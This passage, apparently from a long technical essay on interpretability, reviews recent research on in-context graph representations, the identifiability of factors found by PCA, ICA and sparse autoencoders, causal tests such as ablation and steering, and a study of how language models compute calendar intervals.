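Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a possible reason. They assume that some heads spread their attention over earlier occurrences of the current word's neighbours, in proportion to how often each neighbour has occurred. A single activation then contains an average over many neighbours, so the network does the averaging that the analyst does in Arditi's example. This average becomes more accurate as the text grows. Its error at position k is at most proportional to 1/√k, so the bound at token 1,600 is a quarter of the bound at token 100. Each later layer repeats the averaging, which weakens jagged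 patterns relative to smooth ones.

In this theory, all occurrences of a word at a given layer converge to the same vector, whatever word came before. The more this happens, the better the plot of class means represents single activations. Arditi's clusters suggest that the convergence in Llama is incomplete, because late activations of the same word still depended on the previous word after well over 1,000 tokens. The network may therefore average out only part of the previous word's effect, and the analyst removes the rest by taking class means.

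One could measure this by comparing, across text lengths, how much a word's activations vary with the preceding word. If Yang and colleagues are right, this variation should shrink as the text gets longer. Their theory assumes the attention patterns rather than explaining how the model forms them. The four kinds of attention they assume account for just over 70 per cent of the attention in the real model.

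### Two graphs in one text

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to distinguish copying from a representation of the whole graph by mixing two graphs. They built texts from 100-token segments, each taken from a walk on either a grid or a ring. When the two graphs used the same 16 words and each supplied half of the segments, PCA of the word averages showed both graphs, in orthogonal directions. They argue that a copying circuit would have produced a single blend.

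But a blend can look like this too. Suppose half of the neighbours in Arditi's formula come from the grid and half from an unrelated ring. The variance of the smoothest patterns on either graph then grows by a factor of about 2, compared with about 1.1 for an average pattern. Both graphs therefore stand out, and they appear at right angles because principal components are always orthogonal. The reported energy measure did not support the interpretation either, since it should have fallen as the ring took shape but rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828.

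They also estimated how much text the model needed before it followed each graph. The grid took longer than the ring, which they attribute to a preference for simpler graphs, since the grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16. A circuit that needs several examples of each pair might also take longer on the grid, because each pair occurs less often there.

Another experiment replaced the last activation of a ring text with that of a grid text ending in the same word. Near the end of the network, this transferred 99 per cent of the model's preference for grid neighbours. But the activation there mostly contains the prediction itself, and at the final layer the transfer would be complete by definition.

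The replacement also increased the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared next to that word in the ring text. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against pure copying. But the new activation came from a 1,400-token grid text in which each ordered pair of neighbours occurs about 29 times, so the model could have copied the neighbours from that text.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering experiment is better evidence. They averaged the last activation over 1,000 grid texts and over 1,000 ring texts, then used the difference between the averages as a steering vector. Adding five times this vector to the activations for new ring texts recovered 45 per cent of the preference for the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. But the vector hardly made the model more likely to predict neighbours that the ring text had never shown. They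 conclude that copying and a representation of the graph operate in parallel.

A hidden grid distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the random walk moved between 16 hidden places, and each place produced one of four words at random. Each edge of the grid corresponds to 16 possible word pairs in each direction, and a text can give evidence of an edge without containing all of them. The model gave higher scores to words from neighbouring places, even for transitions that had not appeared in the text, which simple pair copying cannot do. Neighbour mixing might still help, because words from the same place have similar neighbours and would receive similar vectors. If so, the similarity that Arditi calls a by-product would be useful for this task.

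### Does the model use the grid?

In a first test, Park and colleagues changed the last word's activation along the first two principal components to match another word's average. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent without the change.

In a personal blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed three directions that captured most of the grid's plane over ten walks. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7. Also switching off the two strongest previous-token heads lowered accuracy further, so Ransome argues that the grid is part of how the model solves the task.

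Both experiments show that the prediction depends on these directions, but not that it depends on their arrangement as a grid. The directions also help distinguish the words. In the artificial example, the first two contain over a third of the variance between words, whereas three random directions out of 4,096 contain less than 0.1 per cent. An induction circuit has to recognise the current word, so removing the grid directions would impair it even if the layout were irrelevant. A stricter control would remove three directions that separate the words equally well but do not follow the grid.

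Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can use the graph for anything besides continuing the walk. They call a representation inert for a prompt if it can be decoded from the activations but plays no causal role in the response. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model on lines and grids of 16 or 25 words.

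In the first experiment, the models either continued the walk directly or read it in the user's message and replied with the next word. The word averages reflected the graph about equally well in both cases, but the models reliably named a valid neighbour only when they continued the walk directly. This fits the induction explanation, because the circuit looks up the current token, which at the start of a reply is a formatting token rather than the last word of the walk.

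In the second experiment, the prompt followed the walk with a few examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The walk moves one step at a time, so the model could not answer by copying pairs of consecutive words. The open models reached about 40 per cent on the 4 × 4 grid and generally did poorly elsewhere. Some of these models exceeded 75 per cent on the same grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule was only part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, reasoning models from 2025, had some success with words on a line but failed on grids.

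Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. Their results concern later tasks, so they don't show whether the grid contributes to predicting the next step of the walk. The failure also depends on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed solved examples before the question, each with its own walk and arrangement of words. These examples improved three Qwen3 models' accuracy on a two-step rule for all five graphs tested. Examples based on a graph of a different shape also helped.

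Matsutani and colleagues also trained a probe to recover the graph from each word's average activation. The probe worked about equally well with no solved examples and with 32, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed. But removing the probe's directions, compared with removing random ones, harmed the model's predictions more when the prompt contained solved examples. The word averages therefore showed the graph about as clearly when the model used it little as when the model used it more.

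## Factors found without labels: when the data do not determine the answer

Every average so far needed labels, such as a token's position, its word or the text it came from. These labels almost fully determine the components. One could still add the same vector to every position component and subtract it from every context component without changing any sum, but requiring each set of components to average to zero rules this out.

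Researchers often do not know which factors a network uses. Without labels, both the directions φ and the amounts α in h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … are unknown, and many choices of directions and amounts may fit the same activations. The factors are identifiable if the data determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the factors or doubling a direction while halving its amounts.

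### A round cloud of points

Suppose activations have two entries, x for topic and y for tone, which vary independently and each follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Their density is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is round.

A second researcher turns the axes by 45 degrees and uses u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. These are also independent and normal with variance 1. The first researcher splits the activation (3, 1) into (3, 0) + (0, 1), and the second splits it into (2, 2) + (1, −1). Both descriptions are exact for every activation, as is the one for any other angle. A larger sample would only show more clearly that the cloud is round. A method has to add a requirement to choose between the angles.

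### PCA: right angles and ranked variance

PCA finds perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance, so it recovers both axes if topic has variance 4 and tone has variance 1. If the variances are equal, the directions it returns depend on chance differences in the sample.

PCA also fails to recover the true directions if they are not perpendicular. Suppose an activation is a(1, 0) + b(1, 1), where a and b are independent and have variance 1. The true directions lie at 0 and 45 degrees, but the first principal direction is (1, 0.62), at 32 degrees. The second is perpendicular to the first and far from both true directions. A new sample would give nearly the same result, so getting stable results from PCA does not show that it found the true directions.

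### Independent component analysis: sources that are not normal

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible. Suppose topic and tone are each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the activations are the four corners of a square. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot determine the axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinate pairs (u, v) = (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0). Whenever one coordinate is nonzero, the other is zero, so they are dependent. Only the original axes give independent components.

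Many ICA algorithms first stretch the cloud until its variance is equal in all directions, then search for the directions along which it looks least like a normal distribution. One measure of this is the average fourth power, which is 3 for a normal distribution with variance 1. For the square, it is 1 along the original axes and 2 along the diagonals. The diagonal value is closer to 3 because mixtures of independent factors tend to look more normal than the factors themselves.

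Independent component analysis (ICA) first stretches the data so that it has equal variance in every direction, which means the factors' original directions need not be perpendicular. ICA cannot separate two or more normally distributed factors from each other, because after the stretching they form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Its basic version also finds no more factors than the data has dimensions, and it assumes that the factors are independent, which is rarely true of factors in text.

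### Sparse autoencoders: few directions at a time

A sparse autoencoder allows many more directions than dimensions but assumes that each activation needs only a few of them. It is a small network trained on the activations of another. Its encoder computes amounts z = ReLU(Wh + b), and its decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Σ z_j d_j + c, where each direction d_j has length 1. Researchers call each unit j a latent. Training minimises the average of

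‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_j.

The first term penalises errors and the second, called the L1 penalty, keeps most of the amounts at zero. Without the fixed length, training could shrink the L1 penalty by making d_j longer and z_j smaller. TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty and keep only the k largest amounts for each activation. BatchTopK applies this limit to a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

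Sparsity can select the wrong factors when two true factors often occur together. Suppose "legal" has the direction (1, 0) and "formal" has the direction (0, 1). Of ten texts, eight are both legal and formal and have the activation (1, 1). One is legal but informal, and one is formal but not legal.

| Latents | How they rebuild (1, 1) | Penalty for (1, 1) | Penalty for all ten texts |
|---|---|---|---|
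| "Legal" and "formal" | 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | 2λ | 18λ |
| The same two, plus one for the combination | 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41λ | 13.3λ |

Both sets of latents can rebuild every activation exactly, but the second has the lower penalty. In the second set, the "legal" latent is zero in eight of the nine legal texts, so a researcher might conclude that the network rarely represents legal content. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions a similar problem in real autoencoders. A latent for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific latent already covers that token.

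The combined latent lowers the loss by 0.59λ for each text that has both properties, so a large enough autoencoder would perform better with it even if the properties were independent. The problem is worse if they always occur together, because then no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

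The data also do not determine how many latents to use. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million, which its researchers considered far too few for a complete set of features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, object that nobody has defined a complete set. They also found it difficult to tell apart features with similar themes in open autoencoders for Llama 3.1. Researchers choose the number of latents in advance, with no limit on how similar two of them may be.

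### The impossibility theorem

Researchers studying disentangled representations try to recover independent factors, such as an object's shape and colour, from unlabelled data. Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible in general.

If z consists of two or more independent factors with joint density p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), there are infinitely many functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. Data generated as g(z) can also be written as g′(f(z)), where g′ undoes f and then applies g. The data therefore cannot determine whether z or f(z) is the real set of factors, and a representation that separates one set must mix the other.

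For the round cloud, f can be a rotation. For other distributions, we can convert each factor to a normal variable with the same percentile, rotate, and convert back. Suppose a text is at the 84th percentile for formality and the 50th for optimism, which correspond to normal values of 1 and 0. After a 45-degree rotation, both values are 0.71, so the text is at the 76th percentile for each new factor. Across all texts, the two new factors are independent and have the original distributions, but each depends on both formality and optimism.

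This is consistent with the success of ICA on non-normal factors. For such factors, f is nonlinear, so if g is linear, g′ is not. ICA assumes that the true function is linear, which rules out g′.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem holds even with infinite data. That leaves three ways to recover the true factors: labels, indirect supervision, and assumptions about both the method and the data. Real data may also have structure that favours the true factors, so the task is not necessarily impossible in practice. The theorem covers only independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the original paper, suggests that a similar result is likely for dependent ones. The theorem also requires the factors to have a density, so it does not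 apply to factors with only a few possible values, such as those of the square.

Sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sums of a few directions, which is the kind of assumption the theorem permits. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether they find the right features, so researchers have to test this.

### Do two training runs agree?

If the activations determine the features and training works well, two runs should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder vectors, and if both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

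By this standard, two runs on Pythia 160M with about 32,000 latents each shared 42 per cent of them. Runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents appeared in only one run. Some of these unmatched latents still had a clear meaning. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, although its similarity to its partner was only 0.10.

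Agreement increased with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found an overlap of over 90 per cent for small L1 autoencoders on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses. They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training objective. If they are right, low agreement does not prove that the features are unidentifiable, since training can reach different solutions even when there is a single best one.

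Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues argue for a milder interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent for Pythia, because they matched only decoder vectors and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. Many latents appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few were in between.

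The unstable latents had little influence. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for the stable ones.

They also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupied similar subspaces, which suggests that the runs found different axes for the same region, as with the round cloud. For example, the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 lies in the space spanned by the three coordinate axes, but its cosine with each axis is only 0.58, so it would count as missing from a run that had found those axes. However, the subspaces' effective dimension was 59 to 65 per cent of the whole space, and random subspaces of that size would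 also overlap a great deal.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that strictly matched the reference was 2 per cent with 5 million tokens and 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features would stay the same with more data.

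Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the features of two such runs converge if the runs have the same objective, the data represent the whole distribution, training approaches the best solution, and all best solutions contain the same features. The last condition is identifiability, which the theorem assumes without showing that it holds for language models.

Even full agreement between runs would not prove that the features are correct, since every run on the ten texts above could learn the same latent for "legal and formal". Identical starting weights can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every Gemma Scope autoencoder started from the same random seed, which probably helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

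### Random networks and random directions

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights and between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each latent, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated it. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance when each token's input vector was new random noise every time the token appeared.

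A random network still gives each word the same starting vector every time it appears. A latent can therefore respond to a single word, such as "small" or "trainers", and have an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores of this kind cannot show that autoencoders capture what a network has learned, not that autoencoders miss it. They also cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

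Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained networks and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and froze the encoder in another. In a looser version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine with its starting direction was at least 0.8. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, with JumpReLU autoencoders in the first row and BatchTopK in the others.

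| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The looser baseline is almost as good as full training, but its directions are less random than they may seem. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a target at a right angle to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training within this limit can still align a direction with a target far more closely than chance would.

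The fixed versions are a stricter comparison. They did clearly worse on explained variance and on changing facts, but fixed directions were just as good for detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues note that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

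Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations with 100 entries from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. The autoencoders had the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types of autoencoder recovered almost none, though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. Since TopK succeeded on the same data, the others must have failed because of their objective or training, not because the data lacked the information.

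When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the known features, while the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. But TopK agreed less between runs than L1 autoencoders in Paulo and Belrose's tests, so the design that agrees most between runs may not be the one that recovers the most features correctly.

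### Features with more than one dimension

A feature may also need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. The round cloud is reducible because any two perpendicular axes split it into independent parts. A circle of radius 1 is irreducible because when one coordinate is 1, the other must be 0.

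Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on such a circle. An autoencoder with four latents, one for each direction along each axis, has an average penalty of 1.27λ per day. With one latent for each day, the penalty is λ. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven latents, which look like seven separate features unless someone examines them together.

To find such cases, the researchers grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and measured how far each result was from being reducible. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekday group ranked 9th by this measure, the group for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the month group 28th. In most cases the circle appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the group was active. Changing the position on the weekday and month circles in Mistral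 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to calendar questions.

Sparse autoencoders led the researchers to the circles. But a continuous circle could also make separate runs disagree, because a set of latents can cover it equally well from many starting angles. Mistral's weekday circle seems to be continuous, since "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "Monday" alone does. The search found few other interpretable features of this kind, and it is unclear whether such features are rare or the method missed them.

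### Right angles built into the method

Some decompositions always produce perpendicular parts, whatever the network does. PCA is one example, and successive projection is another. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, uses it to split each activation into four parts, h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F, which give the method its name, PDSF:

- P is the projection of the activation onto the output vector of the token that the model predicts.
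- D is the projection of the remainder onto the directions along which the prompts differ most.
- S is the projection of what is then left onto the next set of such directions.
- F is everything else, which covers thousands of dimensions.

Each step removes everything along the chosen directions, so the later parts must be perpendicular to them. The activation from the first example, (5, 3), was the sum of (3, 1) for "football" and (2, 2) for "noun", which are 27 degrees apart. Projecting (5, 3) onto the "football" direction first gives (5.4, 1.8) and leaves (−0.4, 1.2). Starting with "noun" gives (4, 4) and leaves (1, −1). Both pairs are perpendicular and add up to (5, 3), but neither is the original pair. As with topic and word in an unbalanced sample, the component removed first includes whatever the two have in common.

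Song and Zhong measured an angle of 87 degrees between position and context in GPT-2. The parts of PDSF are at 90 degrees because of the method itself, and Guda explicitly lists both the right angles and the order of the variances as properties of the method. Other results could have turned out differently. For prompts with one-token answers, for example, the effective dimension of D averaged about 4 across ten instruction-tuned models and did not increase with model width.

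Another such result is the angle between the predicted token's direction and the directions of greatest variance, which averaged 83.8 degrees on the same prompts. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89 degrees from any one axis and about 88 degrees from the space spanned by four axes. If only a few axes are involved, the predicted token's direction is therefore slightly closer to the directions of greatest variance than a random direction would be. Guda, however, interprets the angle as evidence that models keep the prediction separate from other variation.

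## Whether the model uses the factor

A factor can be clearly visible in the activations and have no effect on the output, because later layers may not use it. To find out whether the model uses a factor, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes. Arditi's ablations switched off whole attention heads, but researchers can also change one component of an activation and leave the network intact.

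### Removing, keeping and replacing a component

Let h(x) be the activation for input x, and p(x) the component being tested. The three common tests all change h(x) and then run the rest of the network from there.

- Removal uses h(x) − p(x).
- Retention uses μ + p(x), so it keeps only the overall mean and the component.
- Replacement uses h(x) − p(x) + p(x′), where x′ is another input.

If removing a component harms the output, either later layers depended on it or the edit disturbed them in some other way. If the output is unharmed, the model may not use the component, or it may have compensated for the loss. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions evidence that normally inactive parts of a language model can take over when researchers remove another part.

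Retention tests whether the component is sufficient. Researchers usually edit only one token at one layer, so later attention heads can still copy missing information from other tokens. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with what happens when they keep μ alone.

Replacing a factor tests a more specific prediction. If p represents the topic, changing its value from football to the weather should make the model write about the weather, not just write worse. A common score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of replacements that lead to the predicted output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that this score assumes separate sets of neurons for separate variables, which may not be true of real networks.

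All three tests can produce activations that never occur on real text. Suppose the activation (x, y) is (0, 0) for half of all texts and (2, 2) for the other half, and the output is the larger of x and y. Removing the variation in x sets it to its mean, 1, which turns (2, 2) into (1, 2). The output stays at 2, as if x had no effect. Replacing x in (0, 0) with 2 gives (2, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 2, as if x controlled it.

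The removal and replacement tests disagree because neither (1, 2) nor (2, 0) occurs in real texts. If the network computes the output as y + ReLU(x − y), the second term is zero for every real text but the replacement makes it nonzero, so the replacement test is misleading. The network could instead compute x + ReLU(y − x), which always gives the same output. The removal test would then be misleading for the same reason.

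### A calendar sum

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, applied these tests to a task with a known answer. A prompt might say that a conference is scheduled between January 13 and March 13, and that this is the same time as between May 13 and a date whose month the model must supply. If the three months are A, B and C, numbered from 0 to 11, the answer is

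D = C + B − A,

counted around the calendar. Here it is July. The prompt never states the interval B − A, so the model has to infer it.

They ran all 12³ = 1,728 combinations of months through Llama-3.1-8B (layers numbered 0 to 31) for each of ten versions of the prompt, which differed in the name of the person addressed, the word for the conference and the day of the month. When the three months were all different, the model's first choice was correct in 62.2 per cent of cases, and its top three choices included the correct month in 85.4 per cent. Three months chosen at random would include the correct one 25 per cent of the time. The accuracies below are for the top three.

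With three factors, the decomposition of the last token's activation has eight terms:

h = μ + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC.

- h_A is the average over all values of B and C, minus μ.
- h_AB is the average over all values of C, minus μ, h_A and h_B.
- h_ABC is the remainder after subtracting the other seven terms.

The remaining main effects and two-way interactions are defined in the same way. Within one version of the prompt, only the three months change, so h_ABC, unlike Song and Zhong's residual term, contains no effects of omitted words.

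Any part of the activation that depends only on the answer D must be in h_ABC, apart from its mean. If A is January and B is March, D takes each month exactly once as C runs through the year, so an average over C includes every answer equally and can't depend on D. The same is true of averages over A or B, and all the lower-order terms come from such averages. Similarly, the interval B − A can appear only in h_AB, because for any fixed A it takes each value once as B varies. As with the product a·b·v, the main effects contain no information about either quantity, even though both are simple.

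### Organised by the interval or by the answer

One can measure how much h_ABC depends on D by averaging h_ABC over all prompts with the same D, then dividing the mean squared length of these averages by the mean squared length of h_ABC. Arora and colleagues call this the mode fraction, because they compute it from a Fourier transform. The fraction is 1 if D completely determines h_ABC. For the two-way interactions, they use the difference between the two months instead of D.

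Random vectors would give a mode fraction of about 0.09 for a two-way interaction and 0.008 for the three-way one. The vectors h_AB sum to zero over A and over B, so 11 × 11 = 121 of them are free. A function of the interval alone has 11 free vectors, so the expected fraction is 11/121 ≈ 0.09. For h_ABC, it is 11/11³ ≈ 0.008.

All three two-way interactions had large mode fractions by the middle layers. The mode fraction of h_ABC rose sharply around layers 17 and 18. The variance share of h_AB, which Arora and colleagues call its energy fraction, peaked at layer 15 and began to fall around layers 17 and 18, where the share of h_ABC rose steeply.

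The table compares this organisation with the results of removal and retention.

| Interaction | Organised by | Accuracy after removing it | Accuracy with only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | B − A, through to the last layers | Falls most around layers 15 to 17 | Preserved until about layer 17, then falls sharply |
| B–C | C − B, less so after layers 17 to 18 | Barely changes | Falls sharply around layers 14 to 15 |
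| C–A | A − C, less so after layers 17 to 18 | Barely changes | Falls sharply around layers 14 to 15 |
| A–B–C | D, from about layers 17 to 18 | Falls sharply after layer 17 | Exceeds the unmodified model after layer 17 |

The B–C and C–A interactions are well organised, but the model's answer hardly depends on them. Even the A–B interaction is useful only in some layers. In late layers it is still organised by the interval but is no longer enough to produce the answer.

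In the middle layers, the mean and h_AB together are sufficient even though neither contains any information about C, so later attention heads must get C from its own token. The comparison with the mean alone matters because later layers can recover missing information. Before layer 17, keeping h_ABC gave about the same accuracy as keeping only the mean, so any correct answers at that stage came from information that later layers recomputed.

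To test whether the two stages are connected, Arora and colleagues removed h_AB at layer 15 and repeated the decomposition at every later layer. The usual rise of h_ABC at layer 18 did not occur. Some organisation by D returned later, but the variance share stayed far below normal. The three-way interaction therefore depends on the earlier A–B interaction.

### Organisation without computation

Three control prompts help explain why the unused interactions are so well organised. One replaced the months with fruits, which have no cyclic order. Another asked only for the month after C, and a third listed three talks and asked for the date of the second talk. In the two prompts with months, the two-way interactions could still have large mode fractions, although their variance shares were small. Months that merely appear together can therefore produce an interaction organised by their difference.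 The three-way interaction's mode fraction and variance share stayed near zero in all three controls.

Layer normalisation could cause this. Suppose an activation is the sum of a constant vector m of length 1 and two month vectors of length 1, which lie on a circle at right angles to m. If the months are the same, the total length is √(1 + 2²) ≈ 2.24. If they are six months apart, they cancel and the total length is 1. Dividing by the length leaves a component along m of 0.45m in the first case and m in the second. This component depends only on the difference between the months, even though no layer has calculated an interval for the task. Arora and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that their result agrees with earlier work that traces such geometry to the statistics of language.

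The removal tests are not a perfectly fair comparison, because the interactions differ in size. For one version of the prompt, Arora and colleagues list the average length of the interaction vectors at layer 15 for each difference between months. Excluding pairs of identical months, the averages are 3.3 for A–B, 1.2 for B–C and 1.7 for C–A. Removing h_AB is therefore a larger edit, and its size might explain some of the damage. Removing random vectors of the same length would be a useful control.

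Pairs of identical months had much longer interaction vectors, with an average length of 7.4 for A–B. Including them inflated the mode fractions, so Arora and colleagues left them out of their main results.

### Changing the interval

Steering is less open to the objection about size because it predicts a particular new answer. Arora and colleagues averaged h_AB over all pairs of months with the same interval γ = B − A, which removes everything specific to the individual months. They then changed the activation to

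h + h̄_{γ+δ} − h̄_γ,

where h̄_γ is the average for interval γ. If the model uses the interval, its answer should move by δ months. With δ = 4, for example, an interval of two months becomes six, and the answer to the original question should change from July to November.

They measured how far steering raised the target month's score relative to the third-highest score among the other options. Changing the interval worked best at layers 15 to 17. From layer 18 onwards, the corresponding change to D in h_ABC was more effective. The agreement with removal and retention is good evidence that the model uses these components, and steering adds evidence that it also uses their arrangement. Evidence of this kind was missing for the grid of words.

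The interval also transferred between subjects. Another set of prompts used clock times from 1 to 12 instead of months, and putting the A–B interactions from these prompts into the calendar prompts restored the accuracy lost through removal. In the Llama models, moving interactions from hours to months improved accuracy over the unmodified model, but moving them from months to hours reduced it. Transferring the three-way interaction directly was unreliable, but it worked better after a rotation aligned the directions used for the two subjects.

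### Why keeping less can improve the answer

After layer 17, keeping only μ and h_ABC gave higher accuracy than leaving the activation unchanged. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other terms interfere with the answer in the last few layers. For example, h_ABC might add 3 to the score for July while the main effect of C adds 4 to the score for May, because May has just appeared in the prompt. May would then score higher with the full activation, but July would score higher with only μ and h_ABC.

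This is not yet a practical way to improve a model. Computing h_ABC for one prompt requires knowing which words are the factors and having the activations for all 1,728 combinations. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of factors, so a prompt with five months would require almost 250,000.

The two stages occurred in the same order in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and for weekdays and musical notes as well as months. The result also held for hours in the two Llama models, the only ones in which the numbers 1 to 12 all had the same number of tokens. In the Gemma models, the change was spread over several layers. All these tasks have three factors from the same cycle and a definite arithmetic answer, so the results may not apply to factors such as topic and tone.

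### Additive activations and additive effects

The calendar study decomposes activations by their inputs. The effects of switching off parts of a network can also be written as a sum, but either decomposition can be additive without the other being so. Suppose two heads each add 1 to a coordinate, and a later unit outputs the amount by which the coordinate exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. The heads' outputs add exactly, and the unit outputs 1. Removing either head lowers the unit's output to 0, and so does removing both. Each removal alone has an effect of −1, but removing both also has an effect of −1, not −2.

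Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, measured how such effects combine in Llama-3.1-8B. They studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to repeat earlier tokens even when they don't answer the question. For example, "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" makes the model more likely to name Tokyo as the capital of China. They searched for attention heads whose removal reduces this tendency and divided them into three groups:

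- G contains heads found with a mixture of 19 kinds of relation, such as capitals, colours and parts of objects.
- F contains further heads found for a family of related relations.
- S contains further heads found for a single relation.

They switched off different combinations of these groups and measured Δ, the increase in the score of the correct answer relative to the misleading one. Their additive regression was

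Δ = β₀ + β_G I_G + β_F I_F + β_S I_S + error,

where each I is 1 if the group is switched off and 0 otherwise. It explained 57.2 per cent of the variance in Δ (R² = 0.572). Adding all the interactions between groups raised this only to 57.8 per cent. The corresponding figures were 52.3 and 52.8 per cent for Mistral-7B, and 55.3 and 56.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

The interactions are not negligible, even though including them changes R² only slightly. In the regression with interactions, switching off G, F and S separately changes the score by 2.49, 0.74 and 0.89, which add up to 4.11. Switching off all three together changes it by 5.12, a quarter more. The additive regression absorbs most of this difference into its coefficients. For example, it gives G an effect of 2.94, the average of G's effects with the other groups switched on and off. The remaining 42 per cent of the variance presumably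 reflects differences between prompts and relations, which the regression does not include as variables.

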